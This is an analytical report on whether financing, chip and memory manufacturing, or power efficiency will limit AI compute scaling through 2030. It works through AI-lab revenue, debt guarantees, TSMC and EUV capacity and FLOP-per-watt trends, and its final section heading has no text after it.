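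OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover losses at the third-quarter rate for three years. But it has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If all of that falls due between 2027 and 2030, and revenue starts from a run-rate of $50 billion, revenue would have to grow about 75% a year for its four-year total to equal the commitments. That would leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. If compute took 59% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter, OpenAI would need to slightly more than double its revenue every year.

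Anthropic's commitments are larger still, at $895 billion, but they extend to 2045. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, not much above its current spending. But more of the spending probably falls in the early years, since Anthropic's lease on Google's TPU systems lasts only five years. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's discipline with OpenAI's heavy spending, which had reportedly put investors off OpenAI's shares. By November, however, Anthropic had committed to spending more than OpenAI.

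The claim that investors stop funding AI companies when growth slows has the least support so far. Anthropic's growth had already slowed when it sold shares to the public in November, yet it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It had expected to sell at $70 to $78 a share and got $83. OpenAI met more resistance from investors. It reduced the size of its latest funding round, lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion by Freedom Bunker's account, and postponed its listing until 2027, but it still completed an initial $11 billion of the round. In both cases investors adjusted the price without withdrawing, but OpenAI's stall had lasted only two months, too short to show what they would do in a long one.

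### Borrowing before the revenue arrived

Anthropic's build-out is a good test because lenders had to decide whether to lend when the company was much smaller. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme, with $34.5 billion for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

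A special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money for the TPUs from investors led by Apollo-managed funds. It buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments cover the interest and principal. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

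Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and profits when more are installed, supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can either take over the lease or have the racks sold and make up most of any shortfall. Most of the supported debt carries a rate of 5.75%, compared with 8.5% on the unsupported $4.5 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the supported lenders are also repaid first.

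The higher rate alone would not have stopped Anthropic. At 8.5% instead of 5.75%, annual interest on the $24 billion would have been $660 million higher, about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. The guarantee probably mattered more for how much investors would lend. They lent only 13% of the total without it, and nobody knows whether they would have lent the rest without it at any reasonable rate.

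Broadcom's guarantee moves risk from the lenders it supports to Broadcom. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while all $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks sold for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. The supported lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would receive all of the sale money, and Broadcom would owe them the remaining $16.2 billion. The unsupported lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. Broadcom's exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion, but the cap would matter only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion.

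This works well if one developer fails while others prosper, because another customer would probably want the racks, but much less well in a general slump, when Anthropic would be most likely to default. Broadcom would then be selling fewer chips, used racks would be cheap, and several guarantees might come due at the same time.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 GW of deployments by the end of 2028. If each gigawatt needed the same debt and guarantee as in the first deal, the platform would borrow about $690 billion and suppliers would have to guarantee $600 billion. Broadcom's promise to cover $30 billion is weak evidence that anyone could cover twenty times as much. Epoch AI expects later deals to be easier because lenders will have seen the first payments arrive. If so, suppliers might not need to guarantee such a large share.

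The data centres rely on a similar arrangement with Google. Five project companies borrow to build them and lease them to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

| Project | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
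| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

Debt per megawatt varies considerably. River Bend and Meridian Arc may cost more to build, or their developers may be putting in less of their own money, which would leave lenders with less protection against losses.

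Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75% even with Google's support, two percentage points more than most of the supported TPU debt. One likely reason is that Google's protection starts only when the lease does. Until TeraWulf finishes a building, the lenders depend on TeraWulf. A late transformer or grid connection would delay the rent, so part of the high cost of capital comes from the risk that construction will be late.

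Epoch AI's conclusion that financing won't limit scaling in the near term is therefore reasonable for deals of tens of billions of dollars with a rich guarantor. The conclusion is less certain for the hundreds of billions that developers want to spend later in the decade, especially if several of them need the same guarantors.

### When spending would overtake revenue

Suppose a developer's spending on compute starts at $40 billion a year and quadruples every year, while its revenue starts at $65 billion a year and doubles every year. After t years, spending is 40 × 4ᵗ and revenue is 65 × 2ᵗ. The two are equal when 2ᵗ = 65 ÷ 40, or 1.625, which makes t about 0.7. Spending therefore overtakes revenue after just over eight months, when both are about $106 billion a year.

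The example is close to Anthropic's position. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold, compared with threefold growth at OpenAI. The third quarter's booked revenue gives a starting point of $68 billion a year, dated to mid-August 2026 because quarterly figures describe the middle of the quarter.

| Revenue growth per year | Time until compute spending overtakes revenue | Date |
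|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.5 months | End of February 2027 |
| 2 times | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 3 times | 22 months | June 2028 |
| 4 times or more | Never | None |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If that pace continued, revenue would multiply by 4.6 each year and spending would never catch up with it. If growth has already slowed to about twofold a year, spending would catch up in May 2027.

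Anthropic spent far more on compute than it earned in revenue during the first nine months of 2025, and it survived because investors paid the difference. However, the calculation leaves out about $7.5 billion of other quarterly costs, or 44% of revenue. With those included, Anthropic's costs already slightly exceeded its revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic itself receives about $79.4 billion from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If other costs stay at 44% of revenue, compute spending quadruples each year and revenue doubles, the proceeds would cover the shortfall until about January 2028. If revenue tripled each year instead, they would last only three months longer, until about April 2028, because the fourfold growth in compute spending would soon outweigh the extra revenue. In either case, Anthropic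 could pay its costs through 2027 without counting its other cash, but in 2028 it would have to raise much more or slow its spending.

A developer may well choose to slow down, and will have to once it can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The calculation's weakest assumption is that revenue and compute grow independently. A developer with too few chips has to turn customers away, and cutting its compute budget may lose it the revenue that the compute would have earned.

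Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier estimated for Epoch AI that a 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the equipment lasts six years, the data centre has to earn about $7.2 billion a year to cover those costs, before interest or profit. If the equipment lasts three years, as Burry believes, the figure is about $13.6 billion a year.

At that price, a trillion dollars of capital expenditure would buy about 26 GW, which would have to earn between $190 billion and $360 billion a year. If the industry's existing revenue of about $175 billion were just enough to support its existing capacity, total revenue would need to double on the six-year assumption and triple on Burry's. This test is too strict in some ways, because buildings last longer than chips and hyperscalers use some of their new equipment for search and advertising. But spending another trillion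 dollars the following year would require revenue to rise by a similar amount again. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has more than doubled every year since 2023, so the six-year assumption requires slower growth than the two companies have had recently.

### Tokens are not dollars

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year, based on Google's token counts and Exponential View's total for all providers. It also estimates how much programmers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. The paper applies this level of use to the 47% of the world's roughly 30 million programmers who might use AI daily. The result is an estimate of potential demand, and actual demand is lower unless other employers allow as much use.

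If they do, today's chips would struggle with programming tasks that require the model to read a very long text. Large models would become more expensive, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already lowered usage limits at busy hours and encouraged customers to work at other times.

However, supply may be growing faster than the 3.4-fold a year that the researchers estimated. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. This faster growth in capacity narrows the gap with demand but does not close it.

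Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that revenue will grow fast enough. Revenue is the number of tokens sold multiplied by their average price, and the price is falling. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If customers bought ten times as many tokens at a thirteenth of the price, they would spend 23% less. Revenue still grew more than fourfold in 2025, partly because customers moved to better and more expensive models. It will keep growing nearly that fast only if new models are worth paying more for, which Marcus, LeCun and Ord question. In a smaller case, OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn after GPT-6.2 failed to impress customers.

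Competition also pushes prices down. OpenAI regained customers in 2026 partly by cutting prices, and in October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. Some token growth brings in no revenue. According to Epoch AI, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month. Anthropic worries about its sales to developers who use Claude's output to train their own models, a practice it is trying to limit. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic's filing gave no further detail on how much revenue depends on this practice.

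Jason Li estimated for Epoch AI that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million advanced AI agents at the same time. To bring in $1 trillion a year, each agent would have to earn between $6,000 and $30,000. That is modest compared with an American salary, but there would have to be enough paid work to keep tens of millions of agents busy around the clock.

Revenue can grow slowly because customers don't want more AI, in which case providers cut prices and chips sit idle. It can also grow slowly because chips are short, in which case providers ration usage and pay extra for capacity. There are some signs of both in late 2026, with price cuts at OpenAI and expensive short-term contracts at Anthropic. Only a slowdown caused by weak demand supports the view that money will limit scaling before chips or power do.

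### Evidence to expect in 2027

The table suggests thresholds for the next year. They are judgements, although several follow from the arithmetic above.

| When | Observation | Money is becoming the limit if | Money is not the limit if |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to February | The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure plans for 2027 | They total less than $800 billion | They total more than $1 trillion |
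| By March | Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue | It is below $20 billion | It is above $24 billion |
| End of May | OpenAI's run-rate | It is still below $55 billion | It is above $66 billion |
| August | Combined run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | It is below $210 billion | It is above $300 billion |
| During 2027 | The next large TPU financing | Debt without a guarantee pays over 10.5%, or lenders refuse it | A larger share goes without a guarantee, at 8.5% or less |
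| Each quarter | Interest costs at CoreWeave and IREN, which borrow to rent out GPUs | They outgrow revenue for two quarters running | They grow more slowly than revenue |

For Anthropic, $24 billion would mean revenue growing 41% a quarter, enough to keep pace with compute spending that quadruples each year, while $20 billion would mean revenue roughly doubling each year. OpenAI's revenue would reach $66 billion by the end of May if it grew 75% a year, the minimum its commitments require. The $300 billion figure for the two companies together comes from You and Bye, who think that revenue at that level, along with better models, would eventually make AI a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stopped in August 2027.

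If OpenAI lists in 2027 as planned, its prospectus would replace figures from unnamed sources with the company's own accounts. It would also show how much of the $750 billion OpenAI could cancel or postpone, which would help chipmakers decide whether to trust its orders.

The reason for a disappointing number matters as much as the number. If a hyperscaler reduces its plans, it is short of money if investors objected, but not if chips or grid connections were late. Similarly, if a small developer without a guarantor can't borrow, lenders may distrust only that developer. But if lenders turned down a project that Google or Broadcom had agreed to support, they would be doubting either the guarantor or the value of the equipment, and the method that financed Anthropic's build-out would stop working for the rest of the industry.

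## How fast chip and memory makers will expand

Buyers can only get as many chips as factories can make, however much money they have. In the formula for a year's new compute, chips are a tighter limit than power if N × f is smaller than P × e. Every extra accelerator also needs electricity, so forecasters who expect factories to expand quickly have reason to expect power to run short first. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, names energy as the only real limit on AI, according to The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’*.

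TSMC, which makes logic dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, takes the opposite view. In October 2026 it told investors that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for power, data-centre construction and its customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. It had sent a team to the United States to inspect power supply and building sites, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC benefits if investors believe that demand is strong, but it also pays for any factory that ends up idle, so it has a reason to estimate demand carefully.

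A chipmaker that wants to expand needs factory space, especially cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made), and tools to put in it. It also has to be willing to pay for both before it knows whether customers will still want the chips. Patel expects space to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and lithography tools after that. Today's lack of space reflects decisions that manufacturers made around 2023. High prices can persuade a company to expand within months, but a new building takes longer than that to finish.

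### What goes into a gigawatt of chips

A logic factory prints circuits onto a wafer layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into dies. Memory factories make DRAM, the working memory of computers, the same way and stack some of the dies to make HBM. Patel estimates that filling 1 GW of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from an older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

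Memory needs so many wafers partly because HBM takes up more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much, and nearly four times as much for HBM4, the version that Rubin uses. Each Rubin also carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation.

Ordinary DRAM would be easier to make than HBM but far too slow. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second in total. According to Patel, the same stretch of the chip's edge would fit at most 128 lines of ordinary memory at about 8 billion bits a second each, or 128 gigabytes a second in total. The accelerator would receive a twentieth of the data and sit idle much of the time.

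### The N3 shortage

SemiAnalysis's March 2026 forecast comes from a proprietary model, so outsiders can see the results but can't check most of the inputs. In it, Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC's N3 process originally served phones and personal computers, but that all the main families of accelerators were moving to it in 2026, including Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3, while Google sharply increased its orders for TPUs. TSMC had not prepared for this demand, and its capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other factories.

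They expected AI's share of N3 output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI over 40% more N3 wafers without any new factories, but TSMC can't repeat it, because going from 86% to 100% would add only 16%. After 2027, growth has to come mostly from new factories, better chip designs or N2, TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process.

These shares can be converted into gigawatts, the unit power forecasters use. Chiam and colleagues counted 437,000 N3 wafers for smartphones in 2026. Those wafers have to fit into the roughly 40% of N3 output that AI leaves to others, so total output must be at least about 1.1 million wafers. Patel's interviewer assumed 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, AI's share of these two totals would be enough for 12 to 20 GW of chips in 2026. If total output didn't grow, AI's 86% share in 2027 would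 be enough for 17 to 28 GW.

The estimate is rough because it treats every AI chip as a Rubin and omits accelerators made on older processes, but it shows what each side has to assume. Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. If it added as much again in 2027, it could power 17 GW of new chips with capacity to spare, but 28 GW would require other countries to supply a substantial part of the electricity.

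Smartphones are the main source of extra N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs if it gave AI 25% of the smartphone wafers, about 109,000. Shifting 5% would yield only 0.1 million more Rubins. By Patel's conversion, the larger shift equals about 2 GW, a tenth of what he expects the United States to add in 2026. The 0.7 million extra Rubins would also need about 340,000 more DRAM wafers.

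High prices can also free up some memory by discouraging consumers from buying phones and computers. If shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the DRAM released would equal, in bits, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much area per bit, so converting all that capacity would yield only 20% to 27% more HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

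Memory makers might also decline to convert the capacity to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but by March 2026 the shortage had pushed profit margins on ordinary DRAM to about the same level or higher. Accelerator makers would probably have to pay more for extra HBM. Packaging was less of a worry, partly because TSMC can outsource some of the work.

### What manufacturers have reported since

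TSMC's later figures fit the forecast fairly well. N3 rose from 25% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, and the company was converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 work. The revenue figures don't separate AI from other uses of N3, so they support the direction of SemiAnalysis's estimate but not the exact 60%.

The dates of TSMC's new factories also fit the forecast that space would remain short for two years. Its second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027. An extra N3 factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan at some point that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Most of the relief is therefore due about two years after SemiAnalysis wrote.

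TSMC has historically grown its total capacity by only about 4% to 9% a year, but it is now directing most of its expansion to advanced processes and expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company is trying to build and equip around 20 factories at once, compared with four or five in the past. TSMC is now willing to expand, but it has to wait for buildings, and it told investors that tools were also in short supply.

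The smartphone part of the forecast has less support. Chiam and colleagues thought phones were the product most likely to give up N3 wafers, but TSMC's smartphone revenue grew 10% from the second quarter to the third, reaching 21% of sales, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). This revenue covers all processes, and phone makers usually stock up before their autumn launches, so some N3 wafers may have moved to AI anyway. But phone orders did not collapse and free a large amount of capacity.

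Memory makers report an even tighter market. Micron has committed more than 75% of its shipments for fiscal 2027 and says it has no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance", according to Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*. SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last until 2030, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026). Both companies gain when buyers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so prices are better evidence. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Sam Altman put the total increase at five to seven times, though he said he didn't know the exact figure.

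Epoch AI's sales data depend less on the manufacturers' hopes. They show that the computing capacity added each quarter is still growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the shortage has not stopped growth. They don't measure how many more chips customers would have bought if TSMC and the memory makers had been able to supply them.

### Patel's lithography calculation

Patel argues that EUV tools will become the limit later in the decade. The argument starts from the number of times a wafer must pass through one. An N3 wafer has about 70 printed layers, about 20 of which need EUV, so the 55,000 N3 wafers for 1 GW need about 1.1 million passes. Patel estimates about 2 million passes in total, including those for the other 176,000 wafers. That leaves about 900,000 passes for those wafers, or about five each, which is plausible because memory relies on EUV less than logic does.

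One tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes need 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The tools can be used again the next year, so 3.5 of them are enough for 1 GW of new chips every year.

Patel estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools, and that ASML will make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030. If output rises steadily between 2027 and 2030, ASML will add about 430 tools over the five years, for a total of 680 to 730. Patel uses 700 and divides by his estimate of 3.5 tools per GW to get 200 GW a year. Elsewhere in the interview he puts ASML's current output at 60 tools a year, but a difference of ten tools changes the result by only about 3 GW.

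A bigger problem is that the 700 tools include every one that ASML will ship during 2030. ASML builds each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and tests it, which takes many months. Without the last 100 tools, the limit is about 170 GW.

Faster tools would raise the limit. Patel ignores improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple, although he says ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the 430 new tools made 50% more passes than today's, the whole fleet would do the work of about 920 current tools and could make chips for about 260 GW a year. These gains would have to come mainly from the current type of machine. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's next type, High-NA, until 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

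Demand from other buyers of advanced chips would lower it again. The table shows how much AI could get in 2030 with all of the capacity or only half.

| EUV tools in 2030 | Chips if AI takes everything | Chips if AI takes half |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's 700 | 200 GW a year | 100 GW a year |
| 600, without those shipped in 2030 | 170 GW a year | 85 GW a year |
| 700, with new tools 50% more productive | 260 GW a year | 130 GW a year |

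Whether any of these limits matters depends on how fast AI grows. If annual American additions grew 50% a year from Patel's 20 GW in 2026, they would reach 101 GW in 2030 and use half of his 700 EUV tools, before counting other countries. At 30% a year they would reach 57 GW, and EUV tools would probably not limit growth.

How much lithography capacity AI can take from other customers matters more than how many tools ASML adds. Chips for 20 GW need about 70 tools, a fifth of the roughly 345 that should exist at the end of 2026. AI could therefore expand about fivefold by displacing every other use, while the tools ASML adds by 2030 would only double capacity. AI won't displace every other use, because data centres also need ordinary processors and people will still want phones. But a forecaster who expects AI to displace much of consumer demand has much less reason to worry about lithography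 than one who expects consumers to keep buying.

The price of ASML's tools is no obstacle. Patel puts 3.5 of them at about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data centres they supply with chips each year. Doubling the tools' price would add about 2% to the cost of a single year's data centres. Patel argues that money can't expand ASML's supply chain quickly. Each tool needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses. The most important supplier is the German company Zeiss, where he guesses that fewer than a thousand people do this work.

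Yet he also says that ASML and Zeiss haven't tried to expand on a large scale, so his figure of 100 tools in 2030 is partly a forecast of what they will choose to do. If they decided in 2027 that AI would need twice as many, they would have about three years to train people and equip workshops, and some of that effort could increase output before the end of the decade.

Memory makers also plan to stack DRAM cells in many layers, which would greatly increase the number of bits per EUV pass, but Patel doesn't expect this until the end of the decade or early in the next. Older 7-nanometre factories can make AI chips without EUV, but the same work would take more of these chips, and large models slow down whenever data has to cross from one chip to another.

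### Why manufacturers hesitate

Memory makers lost money in 2023, and Patel says they built no new factories for three to four years because prices were so low. He says it was clear by 2024 that models reading longer texts would need much more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. A factory takes two years to build, so new ones will add little supply before late 2027 or 2028.

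Memory makers' caution hurt AI developers badly, but it wasn't foolish. Suppose a memory factory costs $20 billion. If demand is still strong when it opens, it brings in $34 billion after running costs and makes a $14 billion profit. If demand has collapsed, it brings in only $8 billion and loses $12 billion. The factory is worth building only if the chance of strong demand is above about 46%, because 0.46 × 14 is about equal to 0.54 × 12. After the 2023 memory slump, a company might want better odds than that, especially if its existing factories are earning record prices and a new one would bring those prices down.

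Now suppose a customer pays $6 billion in advance towards later purchases, and the manufacturer keeps the money if the customer never buys. The possible loss falls to $6 billion, and the factory is worth building if the chance of strong demand is above 30%. A manufacturer that put that chance at 40% would build only with the payment.

According to Patel, Nvidia got ahead of its rivals by offering TSMC orders it could not cancel, and possibly deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Infobae reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have signed long-term agreements that reserve much of their production for cloud companies and Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

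At an event in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Altman gave manufacturers a new reason to be careful. He said that many chip companies were negotiating with their suppliers while "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". According to a longer account of his remarks, 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), AI chips long had essentially one supplier, so anyone planning wafer production could ask companies like OpenAI how much they needed, but now several chip companies each expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others.

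This could mislead manufacturers. Suppose AI developers want 10 million accelerators next year, and three chip designers each expect to sell them 5 million. Together, the designers ask manufacturers for the parts for 15 million. If the manufacturers can supply parts for only 12 million, they see a shortage of 3 million and start building more capacity, even though they can already supply parts for 2 million more accelerators than developers want.

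This error is the opposite of the caution that Patel blames for part of the shortage, but both can happen at once if designers ask for too many chips and manufacturers cut the request. TSMC checks data centres, power and finances, which helps guard against excess orders because developers can fill a building with only one set of chips. But Patel notes that many data centres could take chips from more than one supplier, so TSMC may know the total demand and still make too many of one design.

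OpenAI would benefit from a glut of chips because prices would fall, so Altman's warning is more credible than a similar one from a chipmaker. OpenAI's revenue had stalled, so he may also have been preparing suppliers for smaller orders. According to Duprey, Altman expected demand to keep growing in the long run and doubted only that supply would match it over shorter periods.

Those who expect manufacturers to expand reply that long contracts and prepayments have already dealt with this risk. These have moved some of it to buyers, but a contract protects a manufacturer only if the customer can pay. Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports financially. If one of them failed, Nvidia could lose the sales and the money it had put in, and still have to pay for wafer orders it could not cancel.

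Contracts are also much shorter than a factory's working life. Micron's commitments for fiscal 2027 cover a period before most new memory factories open, and even the three-year deals that Nvidia was negotiating in March 2026 would cover only a small part of a new factory's life. These contracts are probably enough to justify the factories now under construction, but they give ASML and its suppliers much less reason to prepare for demand that might arrive in 2030.

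### Signs to look for by early 2028

The thresholds below are judgements, based where possible on current forecasts.

| When | Observation | Chips are more likely to bind if | Chips are less likely to bind if |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | TSMC's guidance for 2027 capital expenditure | It is below $75 billion | It is above $85 billion |
| First half of 2027 | New HBM contract prices | They rise more than 25% | They stay flat or fall |
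| Third quarter of 2027 | N3 production in Arizona | It slips into 2028 | It starts on time |
| January 2028 | EUV tools that ASML shipped in 2027 | There were fewer than 75 | There were more than 95 |
| Each quarter | Wait between delivery of accelerators and their use | It is a few weeks | It exceeds two quarters because sites lack power |

In October, TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, Shanghai Metals Market gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. High spending in 2027 would mainly affect supply in 2029 and 2030, when the factories it pays for would be running.

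The threshold for HBM is based on its competition with ordinary DRAM for the same factories. If DRAM prices keep rising 10% to 15% a quarter, they will be 21% to 32% higher after two quarters, and HBM prices would have to rise about as much for manufacturers to have the same incentive to make it. A flat HBM price would suggest that its buyers no longer need to outbid the rest of the memory market. For ASML, Patel expects about 80 tools in 2027, so 95 that year would nearly match his figure for 2030.

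Finished accelerators waiting for electricity would be the most direct evidence that power had become a tighter constraint than chips, even if TSMC and Micron were still reporting shortages. But companies rarely publish how many accelerators are waiting, and they may be waiting for something other than power. Altman says that memory, server assembly, data-centre capacity and the occasional "random component" have each held OpenAI back at different times.

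## How quickly computation per watt improves

If e, the FLOP/s per watt in the first section's formula, rises quickly, the same computation needs less electricity, so power is less likely to run short before chips do. Epoch AI and its partners have used growth rates for e ranging from 1.28 to 1.52 times a year. After four years, the higher rate would give about twice as much computation per watt as the lower one.

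### What counts as computation per watt

"FLOP per watt" is shorthand for FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is also the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Even for a single chip, the figure varies greatly with what people include. The table gives five values for the H100, all calculated from numbers in Epoch AI's 2024 report.

| What the figure covers | Number format | Peak or achieved | Trillion FLOP/s per watt |
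|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 8-bit | Peak | 2.8 |
| Chip | 16-bit | Peak | 1.4 |
| Whole facility | 8-bit | Peak | 1.2 |
| Whole facility | 16-bit | Peak | 0.6 |
| Whole facility | 16-bit | Achieved | 0.24 |

The last row is based on the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta ran 16,000 H100s for 72 days to perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 40% of its 16-bit peak. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The highest figure in the table is 12 times the lowest, so comparing two chips means little unless both figures are calculated on the same basis.

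These figures are for computation per watt of power capacity, the most that a chip or site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. If Meta's cluster was typical, it got 0.3 to 0.4 trillion FLOP/s from each watt it drew. A utility still has to be able to supply the peak, so capacity is the better measure for judging whether power will run short.

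Better cooling can raise a facility's computation per watt, but not by much. The computers in the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks can draw 15.7 GW, and the sites can draw 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. Even if the overheads used no power, efficiency would rise by only 30%, and that gain could not be repeated.

Number formats matter more. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy, and the chip has less data to move. An H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16, so a developer who switches can double FLOP per watt without buying a new chip.

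However, the 8-bit operations are less precise. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, warns that developers may not get the full doubling in practice, because lower precision can make training less effective and the chips may run further below their peak. A full doubling spread over five years would add about 15% a year to efficiency growth, but only for those five years.

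FLOP per watt also differs from FLOP per chip. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at peak, but it draws 1,000 watts instead of 700, so it does only about 1.6 times as much computation per watt. FLOP per dollar also depends on price, so Nvidia could raise it by charging less for the same chip. Sales figures often show only one of these three measures. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power. The average chip was therefore about 21% faster, but these figures don't show whether it did more computation per watt.

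### Between 1.28 and 1.4 times a year

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that computation per watt grows 1.28 times a year, based on GPUs used for machine learning between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now gives roughly 1.4. The difference comes mostly from which chips each estimate includes, not from a sudden speedup in the efficiency of new chips.

EPRI compares two datasets on computation per watt. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that it grew 26% a year across 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023, with a range of 23% to 29%. A set of nine widely used AI chips since 2019 gives 40% a year, with a range of 30% to 60%. The first result is statistically sounder, but the second is more relevant to forecasting AI power demand because a handful of leading chips make up most of the new capacity.

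The latest chips in EPRI's comparison improved at different rates. Efficiency rose about 27% a year between the H100 and the B200, which arrived about two years later. Google's sixth-generation TPU was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, released only 13 months earlier. Computers of all kinds have become 30% to 55% more efficient a year since 1950, a pattern known as Koomey's law, and EPRI expects no physical limit to stop this for at least a decade.

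Computation per watt could grow 1.8 times a year only if developers used shorter number formats as well as better chips. If chips improved 1.4 times a year, developers would have to halve the length of their numbers about every 2.8 years. Starting from 8 bits in late 2026, they would reach 4 bits in 2029 and 2 bits, which allow only four values, in 2032. Growth of 1.8 times a year is therefore possible until about 2030 if 4-bit training works well, but it would be hard to sustain after that.

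Nvidia has claimed a much larger gain, saying that the B200 is 25 times as efficient as the H100 on particular inference tasks. Output on those tasks also depends on memory and software, so this vendor's figure can't replace 1.28 or 1.4 in the formula. EPRI uses peak speed instead when it compares chips for large training runs.

### Checking 1.4 against data centres

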